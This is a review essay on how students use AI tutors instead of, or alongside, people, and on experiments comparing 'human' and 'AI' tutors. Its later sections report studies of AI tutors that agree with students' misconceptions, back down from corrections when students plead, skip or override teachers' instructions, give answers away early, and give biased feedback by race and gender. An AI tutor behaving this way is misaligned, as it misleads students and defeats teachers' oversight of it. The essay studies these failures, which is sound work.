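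Five students worried about relying on the tutor, especially the chatbot. The student who liked that it never slept also said, "I actually tend to forget a lot of things," and attributed this to how easy it was to find information. Another consciously tried not to become dependent, fearing that their proof-writing skills would suffer. These students found the tutor useful, so a general dislike of AI is unlikely to explain their worries.

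### When classmates pass the question to ChatGPT

If more students take their questions to chatbots, those who would rather ask a person may find it harder to get help. Irene Hou, who also led the survey of 47 computing students described earlier, studied this with a new group in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025). She and her colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen of them said that when students asked each other for help, the request now often went through AI.

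One student who had never used generative AI found that when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. Another student described putting classmates' questions into ChatGPT and passing on the replies. The classmates thanked her warmly, though she felt that "I did nothing." A third said that anyone who admits to struggling is likely to hear "just ChatGPT that instead".

A classmate who tells a student to take a difficulty elsewhere is not exactly mocking the student, but the reply may still discourage them from asking again, since it took some courage to admit the difficulty. Students may then turn to chatbots because people have stopped helping, even if they were never embarrassed to ask. Interviews with satisfied users of an AI tutor would probably miss this, because the students who lose out may not be among those interviewed.

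Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their learning community, such as greater isolation. One said that each of her classes used to have a busy Discord server for homework questions, but hardly anyone posted in her new classes. Another had stopped reading other students' questions on Slack and on Piazza, a question forum for courses. When fewer students post, even those who only read the forums see less of their classmates' confusion. An officer of a computer science honour society also saw less contact between beginners and experienced students.

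The 17 students described their impressions, and Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal. The interviewers asked what had changed since generative AI arrived, which encourages students to blame AI for changes that may have had other causes. One student complained that his peers had become less social but said AI had affected him "only a little bit". Another said getting unstuck faster left him more time for the programming he enjoyed.

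Two larger studies give the complaint some support. Hyrynsalmi, Tuape and Knutas surveyed 94 first-year software engineering students for *Person is a person, a tool is a tool* (2025). Half used generative AI as their main source of help, and 43% said ChatGPT reduced their need to interact with peers. Most still thought peer support mattered for their learning, and a reduced need to interact with peers does not necessarily mean less interaction.

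Ko and Stephens-Martinez (2026), in *Connecting Computing Students' External Help Resource Preferences and Internal Help Resource Usage*, had records of what students did in 26 offerings of four computing courses, with 3,921 enrolments, between 2021 and 2025. Use of the courses' own help fell in some courses but not in others. Students who more strongly preferred outside sources tended to use the course's help less. One would expect this if chatbots were replacing teaching staff, but outside sources include more than AI, and students may also have turned to them because the course's help was poor or hard to get.

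### Embarrassment about using AI

People nearby may judge a student for using a chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't judge the student's questions. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues interviewed 19 computing undergraduates at four American universities between July and November 2025. The interviewers were also undergraduates, so that participants would feel freer to talk. Students described closing tabs and dimming their screens to hide their AI use. One switched tabs when his professor walked behind him, although he was only having ChatGPT summarise or explain a text. Another said she would "lowkey judge" classmates who used ChatGPT, so she avoided using it in front of strangers.

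Some students felt like cheats even when their teachers allowed AI. Several said they had resolved to stop using it, then went back to it when a deadline approached. A few compared this to addiction, a word the interviewers had not introduced. These students felt they had little control, but the comparison does not show that they were clinically addicted.

This secrecy could make it harder for an AI tutor to lead students towards their teachers. The obvious way is for students to take the chatbot's explanation to office hours and ask whether it is right, but students who hide ChatGPT from a passing professor are unlikely to do that because they would have to admit to using it.

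Hamilton and colleagues also report the clearest case of a student turning to AI instead of a teacher out of embarrassment. She could have gone to her professor's office hours, but felt that he knew she was struggling and that "it's harder to talk to him in person". Hamilton and colleagues attribute her withdrawal to shame about using AI, but the words they quote are about struggling in the class. If embarrassment about the coursework came first, the chatbot let her get help without overcoming it.

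### What people offer besides answers

A student who asks a chatbot to avoid a professor may get a good answer but miss something they would not have thought to ask about. Jean Rhodes, the psychologist who told The Markup about students' fear of standing out, gave the example of a student who wants to change major. A chatbot might direct the student to the registrar's office, while an adviser might ask why and so learn about a problem or an ambition that the student had not planned to mention. One of the students Hou and colleagues interviewed similarly said that conversations with people can bring "knowledge that you weren't really intending to get".

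Rhodes also argues that asking for help builds relationships that can later lead to friendship, mentoring or a job. The sociologist Daniel Chambliss told The Markup that success at college depended on having two or three close friends and one or two trusted adults. Yesenia Pacheco, a student returning to community college, planned to keep going to office hours because a chatbot "isn't going to give you a letter of recommendation".

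Rhodes and Sarah Schwartz, a former doctoral student, created Connected Scholars, a course that teaches students why mentors matter and how to approach them. According to The Markup, students who take it are three times more likely to graduate. The course may account for only part of that difference, because students who choose it may already be more determined to finish. Rhodes and her colleagues found that the key was helping students overcome their aversion to asking for help. Students can get answers from an AI tutor without overcoming that aversion.

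Rhodes does not object to students using chatbots. Her argument applies most strongly to students who would otherwise have asked a person. A student who would have asked nobody does not miss out on a relationship by asking ChatGPT, and at least gets an answer. But if getting answers from ChatGPT removes that student's last reason to approach someone, the student may miss out on a relationship later.

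### Reassurance and company

Some students want comfort from AI as well as explanations. In the proof course, one student said the tutor made them feel "less hopeless" about starting a problem, and four used it as a "sanity check" on finished work. Students might also get this kind of reassurance about coursework from a classmate who compares answers with them.

The international students sometimes also turned to AI for company or everyday advice. One who had felt lonely said that "random conversation" with AI helped. Another asked ChatGPT for cooking advice because her parents, in another time zone, were probably asleep. Yet most did not use AI for emotional support. Of the 60 students surveyed, those who used it for psychological difficulties such as homesickness and stress mainly used it to manage their time. One interviewee said they would be "creeped out" by an AI built to become a friend.

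The Markup also cites research by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which the most frequent ChatGPT users were more likely to be lonely. Lonely people may turn to ChatGPT more, or heavy use may leave less time for other people. The finding concerns ChatGPT users in general, so it is weak evidence about students who mainly want help with calculus. Individual students have described in interviews finding company in a chatbot, but there is no sign in the interviews that this is a common reason for using an AI tutor.

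### Towards teachers or away from them

Whether making it easier to ask for help brings students closer to their teachers depends largely on what they would have done without the chatbot. The chatbot gives help to students who would have kept quiet, but it may replace a conversation with a teacher for those who would have gone to office hours. The same student may keep quiet about basic questions and ask the lecturer hard ones in the same week.

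One international student interviewed had AI check the grammar of messages before sending them to teammates, which made it easier to talk to them. Another student avoided her professor's office hours. Private help from the chatbot was enough to get her through the work, and she had no pressing reason to ask a person.

Better models may make that more common. Penney and colleagues' students went to people for help with new topics because they doubted ChatGPT's accuracy, and many of the proof students found teaching assistants more thorough. Both groups used models much less capable than those of late 2026. If students go to teachers mainly when a chatbot's answers aren't good enough, they will go less often as the answers improve. Students who want encouragement, advice or a reference will still have a reason to go.

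Islam, Ahmed and Liao (2026), in *When GenAI Usage Backfires*, propose that using AI makes students avoid asking people for help, and so reduces their engagement with peers and instructors. They plan to study this with survey data. It would be hard to tell from a single survey whether the AI use or the avoidance came first, because students who already avoid people have more reason to use AI.

In interviews too, students can explain why they did not go to office hours, but they can only guess whether they would have gone if ChatGPT did not exist. As with the surveys, the most withdrawn students are also the least likely to take part. Most of these interviews were with computing students, who may be unusually comfortable with chatbots. Researchers could better test whether AI tutors change how often students ask people for help by giving a tutor to some classes and not others, then counting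 visits to office hours and posts on course forums over a whole term. They would need to know who had been asking for help beforehand, because the total could stay the same if shy students started coming while regular visitors stopped.

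## What changes when the same tutor is called human or AI

Unlike a teacher, a chatbot is not a person. It also replies immediately and in writing, and its explanations may be better or worse than a teacher's. Students who feel more at ease with a chatbot can't easily tell which of these differences is the reason. Researchers can find out more by keeping the help the same and changing only who students think is giving it.

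To test the effect of the label, the quality of the help has to stay the same, because students respond to quality even when they do not know who or what provided the help. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) describe a study by Er and colleagues in which students on a Java course found an instructor's feedback more useful than GPT-4's and improved their work more with it, without knowing which they had received. Simply comparing teachers with chatbots would mix that difference in quality with any reaction to the word "AI".

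### One tutor under two names

Vu and colleagues recruited 27 students from introductory courses for computer science majors in late 2025 and early 2026. Each student had two tutoring sessions of about 30 minutes over Discord, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor", and the researchers varied which came first. In both sessions the same researcher, an experienced instructor, typed the replies. A study in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine is called a Wizard of Oz study. To explain the AI's slow replies, the researchers told students that they had added a delay to allow time for reflection.

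The students read short Python programs and described in plain English what each one did. The tutor worked from a protocol with ready-made phrases for greetings, praise and common mistakes, gave small hints before explicit ones, and let students choose how hard the next problem should be. For the first ten students, the tutor knew whether the role was human or AI. Because this might affect the teaching, the researchers hid the label from the tutor for the other 17. The tutor's supportive or informal language in the chat logs did not change significantly after the switch.

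After each session, students filled in a questionnaire based on self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Autonomy support covered such things as whether the tutor offered choices and understood the student. Relatedness covered whether the two got along and whether the tutor cared. These were the median scores:

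| Measure | Maximum | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | *p*-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autonomy support | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Competence | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Relatedness | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Vu and colleagues compared each student's two scores using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences by size. Because running four tests makes a chance finding more likely, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a *p*-value below 0.0125. None of the differences met that threshold. But a study of 27 students could easily miss a moderate difference, so this is not good evidence that the label makes no difference. The largest gap was in relatedness, and much of it came from two statements, "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me".

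### Pressure from a person, doubts about a machine

In interviews afterwards, 20 students had a good overall impression of the "AI" and 19 of the "human", and 13 remarked on how similar the two were. Five felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One said that with an AI they could "make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge". Another did not want to "overwhelm the human tutor with a barrage of questions" and was more comfortable sending the AI several messages at once. Some of the students Penney and colleagues interviewed seemed relieved simply to be typing instead of speaking. But students in this comparison typed to both tutors, so the extra pressure probably came from believing that a person was reading.

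Some students found the pressure useful. One felt "more pressure to like try harder" knowing there was a human behind the messages, and four said the human motivated them more. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One preferred knowing that a person "has got my back". Another objected when the AI wrote "haha", saying "I know you're not actually laughing".

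The label also changed how some students wrote. Nine said they were chattier or friendlier with the human. Seven gave the AI more explicit detail because they expected the human to work out what they meant. Three did the reverse, including one who organised their thoughts before writing to the human but let the AI organise them otherwise. Penney and colleagues' students had explained themselves more to a human tutor than to ChatGPT. These differences may matter for learning, since putting a difficulty into words can help a student understand it. Half of Vu and colleagues' students reported no difference in how they behaved.

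These students had little to lose by looking foolish, because the tutor was a stranger, the problems came from outside their course and nobody was grading them. They might feel more embarrassed, but also more encouraged, in front of a lecturer they see every week. Two half-hour sessions cannot show how either feeling would develop over a term.

Vu and colleagues also did not check whether students believed the labels. Several students thought the human sounded like an AI, and one suspected that the tutor was either "really trying to emulate the AI or it was AI". Such doubts would make the two sessions feel more alike and could hide a real effect. Another reason for caution about the interviews is that the researcher who analysed them had also played both tutors.

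### Whether the label changes trust

Other researchers have studied feedback on written work, which allows larger samples. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky et al., 2025), 472 students evaluated human and AI feedback before and after learning which was which. Once they knew the source, they rated the AI feedback lower and preferred the human feedback more strongly. The pattern held across academic levels, genders and fields of study. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, a conference paper from April 2026, 73 students rated AI and teacher feedback similarly at first. After learning the source, they rated the AI feedback lower and the teacher feedback higher.

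The wording of the feedback stayed the same, so a change in quality cannot explain the change in ratings. But students who have just learned the source may guess what the researchers expect and adjust their answers. An earlier paper, *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024), found that students who guessed the source wrongly tended to rate AI feedback higher, while those who guessed correctly preferred human feedback. Believing that a person wrote the feedback may have made students like it, or they may have liked it first and then assumed that only a person could write something so good.

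The AI label seems to have a more consistent effect on whether students think the source cares than on whether they think it is competent. *Credibility and altered communication styles of AI graders in the classroom* (Abendschein, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of written feedback in which students found both the human and the AI grader credible but rated the AI lower on goodwill, meaning how much it seemed to care. In the second study, students rated the AI higher on goodwill when its feedback used warmer, more personal language. Vu and colleagues also found the largest gap on relatedness and none on competence. Some of their students, however, found warm language from an AI strange.

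Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2024) reported in *Embracing LLM Feedback* that students trusted a language model more than an educator, but their published numbers suggest the opposite. They showed 169 German trainee teachers a screenshot of feedback on the structure of a text, apparently from one or the other. The trust questionnaire used pairs of opposites such as "professional" and "unprofessional", with 1 as the most favourable score and 7 as the least. When participants knew nothing more about the source, the language model averaged 3.34 for expertise and the educator 2.19, which on that scale makes the educator more expert. Participants who felt better about the feedback also tended to give its source lower scores, as expected if low scores were favourable. Unless Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus reversed the scores before analysing them, they probably have the result backwards.

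A later experiment also found that students trusted the source of feedback more when it was labelled as an educator than as a language model. In *Quality counts?*, Ruwe and Kuklick (2026) gave 173 university students good and poor feedback under either label. The students rated the good feedback above the poor under both labels, and quality mattered more than the label. In 2023, Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus had also reported greater trust in AI, so a scoring mistake in the 2024 paper may not explain all of the disagreement.

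Students may also hold people more responsible for their mistakes. Chen, Liu and Lee compared reactions to human and AI writing tutors before ChatGPT existed. *My Tutor is an AI* (2022), from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, summarises their results. Participants found the human more credible overall, thought the human had more control over the quality of the work, and were more likely to blame a human than an AI. The students in Vu and colleagues' study were forgiving towards both tutors. One put an error down to the AI's poor memory, and another said of the human's error, "We humans make mistakes".

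### Praise from a computer

Students doubted that a computer's praise meant anything long before language models existed. In *Response to Assessment Feedback*, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) had 464 college students write an essay as part of a course exam and revise it a week later. Some received detailed comments they believed came from the instructor, others received comments they believed came from a computer, and the rest received no detailed feedback. The researchers also varied whether students received a grade and a sentence or two of praise. Detailed comments helped students improve, and according to Vu and colleagues, the supposed source made little difference to performance.

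Whether students believed a computer or their instructor had graded the essay made more difference to how they felt. *I really need feedback to learn* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2009) reports on focus groups with 49 of the students. One who had received a low score from the "computer" said, "thank God it wasn't the professor who read it". Another, who believed the instructor had graded the essay, imagined that he thought "I am so dumb" and felt they had let him down. Students now describe the same relief with AI tutors, and they already felt it when the machine was essay-marking software that could not hold a conversation.

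Students who received praise from the "computer" called it "too generic", "dry" and "meaningless", and assumed that everyone had got the same comment. One said, "The computer isn't warm and fuzzy". A student whom the "professor" had praised felt that he "really knew me" and wanted to do even better, yet the praise was general in both cases. Students in the instructor groups were also touched that he had spent time on their essays, which nobody would think a computer had done. Only eight students in the focus groups had received praise from the "computer", and eight had received it from the instructor with detailed comments, which is too few to estimate how common these reactions are.

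Praise from a person did not always lead to more work. One student wondered whether the instructor's praise meant the essay was already good enough. The computer label also had an advantage, because students felt free to reject the computer's suggestions. Seven of the eight students in one group thought some of its comments did not apply to their essays, and several ignored the ones that made no sense to them. Students today may be less willing to reject an AI tutor's advice, since a chatbot's fluent replies are much more convincing than 2008 software was.

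Students can learn from praise that they are on the right track and that someone thinks well of them. An AI tutor's praise can serve the first purpose if it is accurate. One of Vu and colleagues' students valued the AI's "nice thinking" as a sign of being on the right track and said it gave them more motivation to continue. Another had started with little confidence and felt able to succeed after the AI's compliments. The second purpose depends on the student believing that somebody has formed an opinion. Students who feel safe with an AI tutor because it cannot think less of them therefore have reason to doubt that its praise reflects a good opinion of them.

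### Working harder for a person

Students who worry about disappointing a teacher may avoid asking questions, but they may also prepare more carefully. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) tested whether people work harder when they think a person is giving them feedback. The researchers recruited 150 adults through Prolific for a tutorial on making pictures with code, and analysed the results of the 148 who submitted any code. These 148 had an average age of 37 and little or no programming experience. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. One group received it after five seconds and another after 60 seconds, both with an AI label. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but the researchers told them a human teaching assistant had written it.

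Those who believed the teaching assistant was real, or were unsure, spent about 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial, compared with about 12 minutes for the AI group that had waited equally long. That is 28% more, or 0.61 standard deviations. The *p*-value was 0.013, which narrowly missed the 0.01 threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the length or complexity of the programs they wrote.

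This comparison leaves out the 23 of 50 people in the human group who did not believe the label. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than the AI groups and skimmed the feedback more often. Morris and Maes note that including them pulls the human group's average towards or below that of the AI groups, so telling people that a human was helping did not reliably make them work harder. The disbelievers may have made less effort because they felt deceived. However, the researchers asked about belief only at the end, so people who had lost interest for other reasons may have read the feedback less charitably and decided that a machine wrote it. Believers and disbelievers were similar in age, coding experience and prior opinions of AI, which makes some explanations less likely but does not rule this one out.

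The groups also did not differ in how much they felt their work would be judged. If that is right, an AI label does not always remove the feeling of being judged. However, all participants were paid to submit work to researchers, which might have made them all feel watched. Those who believed in the teaching assistant were also the most likely to say they would have worked just as hard without a reviewer. That fits poorly with the idea that they worked longer because they felt accountable, although Vu and colleagues' students did describe feeling such pressure.

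*Undergraduates' Writing Styles Do Not Vary By Perceived Human or AI Grader* (Governale, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect on a short essay. It compared the ideas, development, organisation and language in the writing of 110 undergraduates who expected either a human or an AI grader. Students may have little reason to impress anyone in a brief task with no further contact. The evidence that a human reader makes students try harder therefore comes mainly from a few interviews and one result that narrowly missed its threshold. If the effect is real, students who already go to office hours could lose the most by switching to a chatbot.

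Waiting had the clearest effect in Morris and Maes's experiment. Among people who knew the feedback came from AI, those who waited 60 seconds wrote programs 0.55 standard deviations more complex than those who waited five seconds, a difference that passed the stricter threshold. Morris and Maes suggest that the delay gave people a moment to reflect. A short wait might sometimes help students, even though they like instant answers.

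### When the teacher's comments come from AI

Some teachers use AI to write feedback that students receive under the teacher's name. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes a student who was so pleased by an encouraging comment that he redid the assignment and resubmitted it. He thought the teacher had written the comment, but the teacher had never seen it. The student might have redone the work anyway, but he evidently valued the comment as his teacher's.

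That kind of encouragement may not last once students suspect AI is involved. Vu and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues in which people felt less supported by a message if they merely suspected that AI had helped with it. The disbelievers in Morris and Maes's experiment did not know the supposed teaching assistant. Students may be more willing to believe a teacher they know, but they may also feel more let down if they find out that AI was involved. Morris and Maes recommend openly labelling AI feedback when students would not believe that a person wrote it. A teacher who reads and edits the AI's draft could honestly tell students so, and Morris and Maes propose testing whether this preserves some of the motivation that comes from a human reader.

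## How AI tutors behave when tested

A student can say whether an AI tutor feels patient and kind, but will find it much harder to tell whether its encouragement was deserved or whether a classmate would have received the same reply. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same question or essay many times, changing one detail such as the student's guess or name.

### Agreeing with a student's mistake

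Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic tutor might accept a misconception, praise weak work or withdraw a correction because the student objects. Students may find such a tutor non-judgemental because it rarely tells them they are wrong.

Training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the score includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, agreeable replies have an advantage. A student who believes a wrong answer is right has no reason to click thumbs-down on a reply that confirms it.

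In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the ratings and other changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update partly because the users who tried it liked it.

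Sycophancy probably has causes other than user approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at successive stages of training. Before training on people's preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Commercial tutors use larger models and different data, so the influence of user approval may differ, but these results suggest that developers cannot remove sycophancy just by ignoring users' clicks.

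*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how much a student's guess affects the answers of five OpenAI models, using 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In one version of each question, the student mentioned no answer. In the others, the student asked whether a particular option was right or said they were choosing between two. Sometimes all the options mentioned were wrong. The models had to reply with a single letter.

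When the student mentioned no answer, accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Mentioning a wrong answer cut GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by almost as much. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, by about 8 points between the most and least helpful mentions. GPT-4.1 was newer than GPT-4o but switched more often to an answer the student had mentioned, on 6.2% of questions compared with 4.4%. GPT-4.1 nano did so on 18.8%.

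A sycophantic tutor works against the students who most need correcting, because it is more likely to tell students they are right whether they have the right answer or a misconception. Arvin also points out that OpenAI sometimes gives smaller models to people without a subscription, so students who cannot pay may get a more sycophantic tutor.

A student's guess is some evidence about the answer, so it can be reasonable for a tutor to take it into account. But a student who asks "Is it B?" wants the tutor to check B. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the problem or explain a disagreement, as a tutor normally would.

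### When the student argues back

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether tutors stand by a correction. They built EduFrameTrap, a set of short dialogues based on 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each dialogue the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again.

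The student pushes back in one of three ways. Some bring in advanced terminology that does not belong at that level, such as relativity in a beginner's mechanics problem. Others say that their notes or teacher support them, or plead with the tutor not to tell them they are wrong. The main test used 252 of the misconceptions and two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model endorsed or substantially blurred the misconception in about 14% of its second replies:

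| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misplaced advanced terminology | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The last row matters most for students who like a tutor that does not make them feel stupid. GPT-5.2 gave way to the pleas in that row twice as often as Claude did, and 28.6% of the time in economics. Claude's main weakness was misplaced terminology, which it gave way to in 27% of dialogues where the student sounded unsure, but in only 12% to 14% where the student sounded more confident. GPT-5.2's results varied little with the student's confidence.

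These rates depend heavily on who judges the replies, because a gentle correction can look very similar to politely giving in. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as the judges. Of 4,529 replies, GPT-5.2 flagged 120 as sycophantic, none of them its own, while Claude flagged 634. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were sycophantic, though other readers might have been more lenient.

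Kasneci and Kasneci also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If that sample was typical, the true rate of sycophancy by their standard would be about 23%. They scored only the tutor's second reply, so the figures do not distinguish tutors that abandoned a correction from tutors that never made one.

*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to find turns in tutoring conversations where the tutor affirmed a student's factual error or failed to correct it. There were 83 such turns for SocraticLM, a model built to teach by questioning, and 40 for the researchers' own tutor. The conversations differed in length, so the totals can't be used to rank the tutors, but the researchers could not call any of them safe in this respect.

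Newer models are good at noticing students' mistakes, at least when the student does not argue. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) gave existing tutoring conversations to four commercial models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and used an automatic evaluator to score their next replies. The models scored 91.5% to 100% for recognising that the student had made a mistake, but only 72.5% to 78% for locating it and 46.5% to 63.5% for giving a concrete next step. A student could therefore learn that an answer is wrong without learning where it went wrong or what to try next. Another evaluator might produce quite different scores, given how differently GPT-5.2 and Claude judged the same replies.

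### Being kind and still correcting errors

A tutor that never corrects students may feel as non-judgemental as one that corrects them without shaming them. The second tutor criticises the answer rather than the student. For example, if a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, the tutor could say that adding the tops and the bottoms is a very common mistake, then point out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 the student started with. The student learns why the answer cannot be right without hearing anything unkind about their ability.

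Kasneci and Kasneci call this "kind-but-correct" and treat its absence as a safety problem. They answer several objections. One is that tutors often should defer to the teacher, for instance over notation. Another is that blunt correction can discourage students, so a softer reply may keep them working. They accept both points, and count a reply as sycophantic only if the tutor endorses or blurs a misconception it should have corrected, however warm or cautious its wording. A third objection is that sycophancy is a quality problem that better prompts could fix. They respond that students trust tutors and rarely check their answers, so a confirmed misconception could last. They have not shown that it does, which would require following students' learning over time.

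*Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, TUM, says a tutor should protect a student's confidence "without protecting the misconception". GPT-5.2 and Claude both did this most of the time. Even when the student pleaded not to be told they were wrong, GPT-5.2 maintained the correction in about 82% of replies and Claude in about 91%.

Training a model to sound kinder may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations whose replies they had rewritten in a warmer style. They asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew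 to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness.

To check whether any retraining would increase errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. A developer relying on such tests could therefore easily miss the warm versions' extra errors.

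The experiment suggests that a student who tells a warm tutor how miserable they are about an exam may be more likely to get a wrong answer than one who only asks the question. But none of these models was a tutor, and the training did not specifically reward them for staying accurate while being kind, so the experiment does not show that warmth and accuracy are incompatible.

### Patience and the teacher's instructions

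In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in mathematics lessons with pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Human tutors reviewed every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

The human tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. Pacing was the most common reason for editing the rest, accounting for 44% of edits. LearnLM often kept asking probing questions after a pupil had solved the problem. One tutor described a typical pupil's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The pupils preparing for the Zhongkao had also disliked questions they could not skip. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone or made the message more personal, for example by recognising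 a pupil the tutor had helped before. One tutor thought that LearnLM's emojis seemed fake and that pupils noticed.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that replied without a human tutor checking each message. It analysed 900 real conversations with 35 chatbots that college and university teachers had set up on Playlab, a platform where teachers write a chatbot's instructions in plain English. Most of the chatbots were for students, and most ran on Claude models when the researchers exported the data. The researchers had each teacher's instructions, so they could check whether the chatbot did what the teacher wanted.

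The chatbots often did not follow their teachers' instructions. They skipped required steps in 53.8% of conversations, and in 37.1% they gave too much information or asked too many questions at once. They broke a restriction set by the teacher in 16.6% and gave away answers too early in 8.6%. Tutors varied widely, and one gave early answers in about 54% of its conversations. Students may trust a course tutor because their teacher set it up, but these figures suggest that the teacher's instructions don't reliably predict how it will behave.

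An AI model labelled most of the conversations. On a sample of 45, its labels matched the researchers' final labels slightly better than two researchers' independent labels had matched each other. More than half of the conversations came from the five busiest chatbots, so the percentages partly reflect how those five were set up.

Liu and colleagues then added general instructions to ten of the chatbots, such as to follow the teacher's steps and ask one question at a time. They compared the new versions with the originals in conversations with 200 college students, who played the intended users. With the original chatbots, 17.8% of conversations got stuck in repetition, which students would probably not call patience. The new instructions cut this to 2.8%, and cut the share of conversations with incorrect content from 10.3% to 2.1%. However, the share with answers given too early rose from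 6.0% to 9.8%, apparently because instructions meant to reduce excessive questioning also made the chatbots quicker to give answers. The participants were not doing their own coursework, so they may have pressed for answers less than students with a deadline would.

### How often the tutor is wrong

The tutors in the LearnLM trial found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages, or about one in 720. Even so, errors this rare add up over a long conversation. If each message has the same chance of containing an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a lesson with 50 tutor messages is:

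1 − (1 − 5/3,617)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.067

The chance that a lesson contains at least one error is about 7%. Over 20 lessons, the chance rises to about 75% if errors in different lessons are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain topics or in conversations where the model has misunderstood the problem. The same total number of errors would then fall in fewer lessons, and those lessons would tend to contain several.

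Five errors are also too few to give a precise rate. Allowing for chance alone, the true probability of an error in a 50-message lesson could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The LearnLM team found the errors by asking tutors to go back over the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count would miss any error in a message that a tutor had approved. If the tutors had missed as many errors as they found, the probability would be about 13%.

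LearnLM had an easier job than many AI tutors because it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. In *EduWild*, where the subjects ranged from writing to health sciences, 10.1% of conversations contained incorrect content, although a typical conversation had only seven messages. The two studies defined and looked for errors differently, so their error rates are only roughly comparable. Still, a tutor's record on multiple-choice mathematics is weak evidence of how it will do on an open question in another subject.

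Students' complaints are another rough measure of accuracy. *StudentBench* (2026) reports on AI tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school entrance test. Students could press a button to dispute an answer, and did so on 523 of 21,769 quantitative problems (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 verbal ones (0.5%). Some of these disputes were probably mistaken, and students may also have missed some wrong answers.

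Feedback can also mislead a student even when every statement in it is true. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, give the example of a language learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb. The learner may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have overlooked agreement with the subject. If an AI tutor supplies the right verb but explains the wrong problem, the explanation does not help the learner. A tutor that corrects every small slip can also make a learner anxious, even if its tone is friendly. The paper does not estimate how often either problem occurs.

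### Whether students get equal treatment

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested whether chatbots are as free of a teacher's prejudices as they may seem. They gave the same 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models. They changed only a sentence describing the writer, for instance as Black, female, unmotivated or an English language learner, and compared the words in the feedback.

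The models gave more praise and less constructive criticism when writers were described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or unmotivated, or as having a learning disability. Writers described as White, male or motivated received more direct criticism. The models used "love" disproportionately for girls, and "powerful" was characteristic only of feedback for Black students. GPT-4o told one student described as Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

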